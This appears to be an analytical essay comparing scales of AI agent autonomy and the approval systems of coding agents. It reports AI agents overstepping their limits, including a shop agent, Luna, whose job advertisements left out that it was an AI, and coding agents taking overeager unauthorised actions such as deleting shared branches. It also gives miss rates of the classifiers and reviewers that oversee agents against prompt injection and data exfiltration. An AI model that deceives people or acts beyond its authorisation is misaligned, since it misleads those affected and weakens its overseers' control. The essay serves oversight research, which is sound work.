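In all of these cases, a person wrote the first instruction, someone other than the agent paid, and someone could stop the work. This evidence supports the claim that no deployed product sets its own ultimate goals. Most of the cases are experiments, and users of OpenClaw, the one widely used product, have more ways to limit it than the owners of the shops had.

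Even if the claim is true, it may not tell us much, because an instruction controls a system only by what it rules out. "Make a profit" rules out very little in advance, compared with an instruction like "Make these three tests pass without changing the test files", which excludes nearly everything an agent could do. Andon Labs could not have predicted from "Make a profit" that the shop would sell candles or that its job advertisements would leave out that its manager, Luna, was an AI. Luna set the goals that mattered to outsiders such as job applicants.

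Where the mandate was vague in these cases, the model's training mostly determined what the system pursued. Claudius's generosity and the Village agents' preference for documents both seem to come from training. The operators didn't choose these tendencies as goals and, as far as anyone can tell, neither did the developers. A vague mandate therefore moves much of the goal-setting away from the user without giving it to a system with settled purposes of its own.

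In practice, even a vague mandate gives the operator a standard for judging the agent, which having no mandate does not. Andon Labs could see that Luna was failing to make a profit, and the attendance policy gave the company grounds to step in. AI Digest had told its agents to pick their own goal, so it had no standard by which to call 52 essays a failure and could only end the week and assign something else. Both kinds of control also depend on the agent accepting correction, which the agents in the shops generally did when someone noticed the problem.

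In 2026, some agents under test pursued goals that their operators had not assigned and would not have approved. It also matters how closely people watch their agents. Andon Labs and AI Digest watched theirs closely because that was the purpose of the experiment. An OpenClaw user with no checklist and no message delivery can also switch the agent off, but may have no particular reason to do so until something has gone wrong.

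## Do the scales for grading autonomy agree?

Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, chooses the stock, but people reviewed the dismissal it recommended. A numbered scale reduces this arrangement to a single grade. The scales researchers have proposed for AI mostly agree on which of two very different systems is more autonomous, but they often disagree about the systems in between because they measure different things under the name "autonomy".

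### Older scales for machines

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in their work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended them to.

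Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, reproduce the list. At level 1 a person does the whole task. From level 2 to level 4 the computer goes from offering options to selecting an action, which the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time, so if nobody is watching, the action goes ahead only at level 6. At level 7 the computer acts and reports afterwards, and at level 8 it reports only if asked. By level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

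Most of these steps concern only whether an action may run. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single level could not describe an agent that runs the three failing tests, diagnoses the fault and chooses a patch without help, but leaves a person to apply the patch.

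The best-known scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) six levels for cars. At level 0, a person does all the driving. At level 1, the car helps with one function, such as steering. At level 2, it helps with several at once, but the driver must stay engaged. A level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under certain conditions, and a level 5 car never needs one. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, identify three things that separate these levels: how restricted the environment is, who handles the harder driving tasks, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

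The car scale combines three questions in one number, but it covers a single task that everyone understands. Language-model agents do many kinds of work, and it is often unclear what taking over from an agent would involve.

### What the AI scales measure

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, defined six levels of autonomy by the role the AI plays. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, is mainly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Level 0 involves no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for routine parts of a task, like a grammar checker. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when a person calls on it, such as summarising documents. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, and at level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person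 gives guidance or does subtasks. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent, which they considered out of reach in 2023.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, graded systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. The researchers work at Hugging Face, and their five levels correspond to patterns in code:

- A simple processor prints the model's answer, which has no effect on what the program does next.
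- A router lets the model choose between branches that a developer wrote.
- A tool-calling system lets the model choose a function and its inputs.
- A multi-step agent lets the model decide whether to continue and what to do next.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the levels of car automation. Their scale runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it can do every task without oversight. At A.2, the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control. At A.3, the system does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, and at A.4, it does every task alone in certain circumstances.

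"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" treats autonomy as one of four dimensions, along with efficacy (how much a system can change and in what kind of environment), goal complexity, and generality (the breadth of tasks it can do). The paper gives AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the same autonomy grade as a 2024 Claude model with tools. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat the two alike, even though AlphaGo's efficacy grade is two levels lower because it can affect only a game.

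Some scales are narrower. Lassiter and Bent describe a four-level scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries: the system only makes recommendations, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. This is close to a shortened version of the 1978 list. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels for research. At level 4, a system chooses its own subsidiary questions within a broad field that people define, and at level 5 it can identify important problems itself. According to the paper, the levels describe human intervention and don't by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit.

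### L1 to L5, with one request

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role that remains for its user. They describe the same agent at all five levels to show that the levels don't require different technology. It has a model that can operate a computer, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents. At each level, the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

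At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report if asked, and offers code completions while the user analyses a dataset. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion, and it leaves judgements, such as which data source to trust, to the user. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill.

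The user becomes a collaborator at L2. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can rewrite anything the agent produces and take over if the agent starts repeating the same searches or inventing references.

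An L3 agent does most of the planning and the work, with the user as a consultant. It asks the user to comment on its plan, say which parts of the literature to explore further, and confirm that its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to edit its output or take over. The agent therefore has to identify what the user can usefully contribute and when to ask.

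At L4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments, chooses its own sources and datasets, and ignores most articles it can't open. It stops when it needs a password, an access key to an analysis tool, or approval for an action the user flagged in advance. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for the user to confirm. An L3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

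An L5 agent turns the original request into a finished report, with code and charts, and works around any obstacle. Its user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but has no other way to affect the work.

These descriptions combine how often the agent asks for help with how much the user can intervene without being asked, but a product can separate the two. Claude Code users, for example, can interrupt the agent at any time, even when they have set it to work without asking. In that setting, it requests as little help as an L4 agent, but the user keeps some of the control that Feng and colleagues associate with L2.

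The scale has nevertheless begun to spread. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts L1 to L5 and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

### Reading autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues graded agents by inspecting applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, without running them. They scored each application on five attributes, two about its possible impact and three about oversight.

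| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools set up in advance | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Order of interactions fixed in advance | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
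| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to end | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Many of these scores correspond to a line of code. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which match the three columns for human involvement. Another setting determines whether code runs inside a container.

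In a study by Cihon and colleagues, three researchers scored the autonomy of ten applications built with the AutoGen framework. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven received the higher-autonomy score for human involvement. The scorers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add tools that AutoGen's settings don't reveal. The applications usually kept the framework's default oversight settings, so whoever chooses those defaults has a lot of influence over how autonomous the products are.

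Code inspection takes few resources and can't cause the harm that a live test might, but it misses a good deal. For example, a person may approve every message from one agent while other agents work beneath it without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues also couldn't settle whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several searches is more autonomous than one that asks after each mouse click. They suggest that the answer might depend on the kind of action that needs approval. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't capture how the agent and the user interact.

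### Three systems on six scales

Three systems that could help fix the failing tests serve as examples for comparing the scales. The first is a chat assistant without tools, which suggests a repair that a person copies into the file. The second is a coding agent that finds the fault and plans the repair itself, but asks before each edit or command. The third is an event-triggered agent that starts when the nightly tests fail, repairs the code in its own branch without asking, and opens a pull request for someone to review.

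The grades below come from applying the published definitions to these imaginary systems, except for the chat assistant's A.2, which is the grade Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5.

| What the scale measures | Chat assistant | Coding agent that asks first | Event-triggered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits an action (1978 levels, 1 to 10) | 3: suggests an option | 5: acts if the person approves | 7: acts, then reports |
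| The AI's role (0 to 5) | 2: consultant | 2 or 3: consultant or collaborator | 4: expert |
| Control of program flow (five levels) | Lowest: simple processor | Second highest or highest | Second highest or highest |
| The user's role (L1 to L5) | L1: operator | L1 by its approvals, L3 or L4 by its planning | L4: approver |
| Independence from the principal (A.0 to A.5) | A.2 | A.2 or A.3 | A.4 |
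| Code attributes: actions and human involvement | Lower on both | Higher for actions, lower for human involvement | Higher on both |

All the scales rank the three systems in the same order, except that some give two of them the same grade. The coding agent is hard to place on most of the scales.

Requiring a person to approve every command doesn't change an agent's grade on the program-flow scale. The coding agent and the event-triggered agent both write and run code, which matches Mitchell and colleagues' table entry for a fully autonomous agent. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a sandbox might be one level lower, with or without approval.

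The user-role scale has the opposite problem, because approval and planning both affect the same grade. The coding agent plans like an L3 or L4 agent, but Feng and colleagues list approval before actions among the controls for L1, and say that an agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. L1 is the right grade for someone who wants to know whether the agent can delete a file unasked, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know who devised the repair.

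The scales also use some of the same words differently. Morris and colleagues' "consultant" is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues' is a person who gives advice when an AI asks for it. The AI does much more of the work in the second case, so a label such as "consultant level" means little without the name of the scale.

Grades on most of the scales don't depend much on who starts the work. The event-triggered agent gets most of its higher grades because it doesn't ask permission. If its owner made it ask before every edit, its grade on the 1978 levels would fall to 5, the same as the coding agent's, although it would still start at night with nobody present. Feng and colleagues define a user as the person or AI that makes the initial request, so a failed test that triggers the agent doesn't count as a user. Morris and colleagues come closer to grading who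 starts the work, since their level 2 covers only AI that a human invokes.

### Is autonomy independent of capability?

Feng and colleagues claim that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Their research-report example supports this, since the model and tools stay the same while the user's role changes. A developer can also let a weak agent do simple, well-defined jobs alone.

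Their proposed way of measuring autonomy fits this claim poorly. In an assisted evaluation, an agent attempts a set of tasks with a user standing by. In the first round the user gives no help, and the agent counts as L5 if its results reach a chosen threshold. Otherwise the user adds the kind of help typical of L4, such as approvals, then L3, and so on until the agent succeeds. If *s*(*ℓ*) is the success rate with the help typical of level *ℓ*, and *T* is the threshold, the grade is

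grade = the highest *ℓ* for which *s*(*ℓ*) ≥ *T*

Suppose an agent succeeds on 55% of tasks alone, 62% with approvals and 81% with advice. With a threshold of 80%, it is an L3 agent. If the developer then switches to a model that succeeds on 83% of the tasks alone, the agent becomes L5, even though its buttons, permissions and instructions haven't changed. Raising the threshold to 90% would take the L5 grade away.

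An agent's design affects the result. If its harness requires approval for each command, the agent will stall in the first round, however good its model is, because nobody approves the commands. The evaluation therefore measures a mixture of what the agent needs permission to do and what it can't do alone.

The confusion arises because Feng and colleagues aim to measure how much involvement an agent requests, but their procedure finds the least involvement it needs. An agent may ask for approval it doesn't need, which wastes the user's time, or, more seriously, fail to ask for help it does need. An agent that confidently submits bad repairs and gives no one a way to step in is L5 by design, but the evaluation could grade it L2 because it succeeds only with a collaborator. The lower grade would make it look more closely supervised than it is.

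Most of the claim holds if the two measurements are kept separate. One grade would record how much human involvement the system's settings require, which an inspector could find by reading the code or watching when the agent stops. The other would record the least help the agent needs to reach a stated success rate on stated tasks. Only the second grade has to rise when the model improves. A developer who compared the two would have good reason to worry if the settings required less involvement than the agent needed to reach that success rate.

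This repair fits how Morris and colleagues had already described the relationship between capability and autonomy. They say greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people should use. They point out that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, a learner or a driving examiner may still want a car with no automation. Capability limits how much autonomy is sensible, and designers and users can choose any level below that limit.

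The repair works fully only for controls that the harness enforces. At L3 and L4, the model often has to judge when to consult the user or which actions are serious enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems. If a developer tells an agent to ask before doing anything consequential, and the model fails to recognise that an action is consequential, the agent will go ahead without asking. It will then have more autonomy in practice than the developer chose.

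### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on safety cases, which developers write to argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, although minor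 updates might go through faster.

Certificates could help people who combine agents from different developers. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it. Certificates could also help testers focus on the right skills, such as long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, or deciding when to ask in L2 and L3 agents.

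Feng and colleagues also give an example of why a lower level doesn't always mean a safer agent. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money on its own, while an L4 agent can do so only after its user approves one step. A test that records only success without help would count only the L5 agent as a risk. In practice the two are about equally risky, because the L4 agent needs just one click from its user.

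The scheme must also account for products with adjustable settings. A coding agent that asks before every command in one mode and never asks in another has no single level. A certificate for its maximum level would have to reflect the most permissive mode, even if most customers never used it. Issuers could instead certify each mode and review it again whenever the developer changed the model, but for products that change often, that could mean almost continuous renewal. If issuers relied on assisted evaluation, they would first have to decide which of its two quantities to certify.

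### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, identified 14 values that these sources bear on, and considered how greater autonomy affects each. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much an agent can assist its user. But so do risks to privacy, safety and security, because people give up more control at each step up the scale. Errors also have more chances to compound.

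Mitchell and colleagues oppose the top level in particular on security grounds. At the four lower levels, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can block some dangers in advance, such as by preventing it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code without such constraints could open a security breach that no developer foresaw, or override the controls meant to stop it. They find no clear benefit that would justify these risks, and recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

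They illustrate the danger with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The case is good evidence for having a person check before an irreversible action, but weaker evidence about code-writing agents, because those computers weren't writing their own programs and a system can do great damage with a single fixed command.

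Mitchell and colleagues also consider the case for full autonomy. Some researchers think building complete agents would help explain human intelligence or offset human error, and others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. Their review doesn't measure how much the risk rises from one level to the next, so it supports caution better than it supports a ban at a particular level.

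Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. One is work where a person's involvement might make the result worse, for instance if the information is too complex for them to follow. Careful development may also be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. One of their examples of an L5 system is Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*.

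The closed-environment exception is sound if the environment really is closed, but many software containers aren't. AutoGen's default container stops an agent from directly altering the computer it runs on but still lets it reach the internet, according to Cihon and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set a stricter condition, considering full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people intend. They also note researchers' concern that very capable agents might escape containment.

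The two sides are closer than they seem, partly because they mean different things by full autonomy. Feng and colleagues' L5 agent still has an off switch and a log, whereas Mitchell and colleagues object to systems that could override human control altogether. An agent that can write any code inside a secure sandbox would be L5 if its user could only watch. It might not count as fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' stricter definition, because the sandbox is a preset constraint. The two sides still disagree about whether people must be able to steer an agent, or whether it is enough to confine it and be able to switch it off.

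### Does one ladder hide separate choices?

Programmers have their own scales. A popular one by the developer Steve Yegge runs from using no AI to building your own system for coordinating agents. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, objects that most arguments about autonomy mix up how much freedom a person gives one agent with how well that person can coordinate many of them. He puts the two on separate axes.

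The first axis is agency. At the low end, an agent suggests actions and waits. In the middle, it works on a limited task and reports back with evidence. At the high end, it pursues a goal and tries different approaches when it gets stuck. The second axis is orchestration. At the low end, there is a single agent, and in the middle, several agents work separately. At the high end, a coordinator keeps agents working continuously through a queue of tasks and calls on a person only when something fails.

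Having separated the axes, Osmani combines them again in six levels of his own.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent makes suggestions |
| 1 | It acts, but asks before anything consequential |
| 2 | It completes a limited task |
| 3 | It works until it meets a measurable condition |
| 4 | Several agents work in parallel |
| 5 | A manager agent wakes on a trigger, hands out the work and checks it |

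Osmani defends using a single scale on the grounds that orchestration matters only near the top. But a programmer can run five agents at once and make each one ask before every command. This setup is level 4 by the number of agents but level 1 by what each may do. He warns about a similar case, in which dozens of agents run in parallel while a person coordinates every dependency by hand.

Two axes are better than one, but the agency axis still combines several decisions. A Claude Code agent with a goal in Manual mode could be rated high on agency because it pursues the goal, or low because it waits for permission. The number of agents may not measure autonomy well either, since ten closely supervised agents could leave a person with more decisions to make than a single agent would.

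An application's overall autonomy rating can depend heavily on how its separate attributes are combined. Cihon and colleagues gave two applications, GPT-Academic and Composio, the higher-autonomy score for both actions and environment. GPT-Academic's agents can interact without limit but always consult the user, while Composio's follow a fixed order and never consult the user. Converting lower, middle and higher into 1, 2 and 3 and adding them up, which Cihon and colleagues didn't do, would give each application a single total that doesn't show these differences.

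| | GPT-Academic | Composio |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3 | 3 |
| Environment | 3 | 3 |
| Orchestration | 3 | 1 |
| Human involvement | 1 | 3 |
| Observability | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |
| Total with human involvement counted twice | 13 | 14 |

GPT-Academic is more autonomous by the simple total, and Composio is more autonomous if human involvement counts double. The right weighting depends on why someone wants the grade, so it can't be determined from the code. A security team might care most about actions and environment, while a manager deciding whether staff can leave the agent unattended overnight would care about human involvement.

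A single scale also implies that a system can gain autonomy only if people lose control. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that high automation and high human control can coexist. A coding agent might work for hours without asking anything while its user can watch it, interrupt it and undo whatever it has done. It would get a high grade on most of these scales, but the grade wouldn't show that the user still had this control.

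Osmani bases his practical advice less on his levels than on how quickly someone would notice a mistake and how cleanly they could reverse it. In his example, agents rewriting a payment system with strong tests, reviewing agents and easy rollback can be given more autonomy than agents writing documentation with no reliable source to check it against. A scale based only on the agent wouldn't capture this difference, because the tests and rollback are part of the project.

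Describing each decision separately avoids these problems but is harder to use. Even three settings for each of the five decisions would give 243 possible descriptions (3⁵), too many for a rule that assigns stricter controls to riskier systems. A short scale can still work for such a rule if it grades only one decision and is labeled with that decision. The OECD's four levels come close, because they concern only who decides whether an action goes ahead. Using those levels, a company could require approval for every payment without first deciding how autonomous its agent is overall.

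## Does asking for approval keep a person in control?

Requiring a person to approve every payment protects a company only if that person reads each request before agreeing to it. Reading each request is harder with coding agents, which can ask a developer for dozens or even hundreds of approvals a day. Claude Code and Codex now let a second model answer these requests in the user's place. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for many of its customers.

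### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares by what the agent can do without asking the user.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing project files and common file commands | Changes the user will review afterwards |
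| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | Studying code before changing it |
| Auto | Almost everything, with the classifier checking riskier actions | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no review | Isolated machines and containers |

Repairing the three failing tests took two test runs and one edit, so in Manual mode the user would get three approval requests. In auto mode, the edit would go ahead without review because the file is in the project folder, and the classifier would check the two test commands. In bypass mode, all three actions would run without review. Even in bypass mode, a user's own rule against an action still blocks it, and by default Claude Code asks or refuses when it recognises a command that would delete the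 user's home folder or another critical directory.

### What Claude Code's classifier decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a safer alternative to running with no checks. Before each action, the harness applies any rules the user has written. It then allows file reads and ordinary edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier.

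The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same evidence before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also slightly increased the number of dangerous actions that got through.

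The classifier has to assess how much damage an action could do and whether the user authorised it, which is harder. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so the classifier should block the deletion. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

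A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. For example, to allow a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, the user has to name the branch. The user can also add restrictions, such as telling Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier can lose such a restriction when the harness summarises a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

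The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file, but not Claude's explanations or what the tools returned. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. But it sometimes can't determine whether Claude looked up a job number or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the missing material, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

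After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

### Codex separates reach from approval

In Codex, the sandbox mode determines what commands can touch, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to ask. Here is how the test repair would go under some of the combinations OpenAI documents.

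| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What happens in the test repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | Codex studies the code, but asks before editing a file or running the tests |
| Workspace write | Untrusted | Codex edits the file, but asks before running the tests |
| Workspace write | On request | Codex edits and tests freely, and asks if it needs the internet or a file elsewhere |
| Workspace write | Never | Codex edits and tests freely, but does without anything outside the sandbox |
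| Full access | Never | Codex has no sandbox and asks for nothing |

For folders under version control, OpenAI recommends running Codex with workspace write access and approval on request. If the tests run offline, Codex could finish the whole repair without asking. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so its limits don't depend on a model's judgement.

When Codex needs to cross the sandbox boundary, it asks the user by default. The user can have a reviewer agent decide instead, a change that OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same size, and the reviewer doesn't check actions inside it. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer sees the agent's progress messages and tool outputs, and it can look up missing facts. It therefore has more evidence about where a job number came from, but the agent's messages could sway it. If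 the reviewer refuses a request, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. The turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without an approval request. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so users answered three requests instead of 720.

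Most of the 10,000 actions needed no approval, so the sandbox prevented more interruptions than the reviewer could have. Anthropic similarly found that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut approval requests by 84% in its internal use.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, a habit usually called approval fatigue.

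The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that people approve requests without reading them carefully. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a careful reader might approve just as many. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of internal Codex use.

Many users avoid approval requests by turning them off or approving commands in advance. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Among active command-line users, 5% had a rule approving every shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers almost as broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had approved every command that starts with "python".

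These users had stopped approving actions one at a time, though not necessarily out of carelessness. Someone working in a disposable container may have good reason to turn approval requests off. Testing whether approval works for people who leave it on requires counting how many dangerous commands they catch.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous approval requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

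The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often their decisions differed, and the remaining figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%, below their overall rate. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

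The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after they had answered at least 50 other requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because the testers missed 83% of the commands when they had hardly started. Cutting the number of requests might therefore only bring detection back to about 17%. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

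That second possibility is the biggest weakness of the study. Developers have reason to be careful with their own employer's database and know which commands look out of place there, but the testers had neither advantage. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often commands that would be fine in a different folder. Anthropic was also studying its own product, shortly before making it the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that these problems probably don't reverse the result, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how an experienced engineer would do on familiar code.

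### How well the reviewing models do on other tests

Both companies had already tested their reviewers on other data. The Claude Code results are from March 2026, when the classifier ran on an older model, and the Codex results are from April.

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code classifier | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code classifier | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
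| Claude Code classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex reviewer | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex reviewer | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads. The 0.7% covers three kinds of attack. The miss rate rises to 9.8% when OpenAI includes other kinds, such as deleting or tampering with data, though it considers many of those misses too minor to block.

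The 52 overeager actions are the most realistic test in the table because Claude attempted all of them in real sessions. The classifier missed nine of them (17%), but with so small a sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

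Anthropic concluded in March that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been running with no checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, since very few of its testers reviewed actions carefully.

Anthropic also looked at harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is more realistic than the tester study, but the modes weren't assigned at random. People may keep Manual mode for their riskiest work, which would make it look worse. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and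 harm is much rarer in ordinary ones.

Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier hadn't simply learned Apollo's examples.

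Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer switched on. This is weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models even in bypass mode, which has no classifier. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Codex's sandbox and reviewer together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had also updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

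### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Suppose an agent submits 10,000 commands for review and ten of them are dangerous. Both numbers are invented, but they let the table below show roughly what each rate would mean in practice. The table isn't a ranking, because the rates come from tests that used different commands, models and definitions of danger.

| Reviewer | Rate used | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands that run | Harmless commands blocked |
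|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13.6%, average in the tester study | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |
| Person after 50 requests | 5%, tester study | 0.5 | 9.5 | Not measured |
| Claude Code classifier | 89%, tester study | 8.9 | 1.1 | About 40 |
| Claude Code classifier | 83%, overeager actions | 8.3 | 1.7 | About 40 |
| Codex reviewer | 90.3%, synthetic overeager actions | 9.0 | 1.0 | At most about 90 |

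The 40 false alarms come from the 0.4% rate in Anthropic's March test. The Codex figure counts every refusal in OpenAI's sample of real requests as a mistake, so the true number is probably lower.

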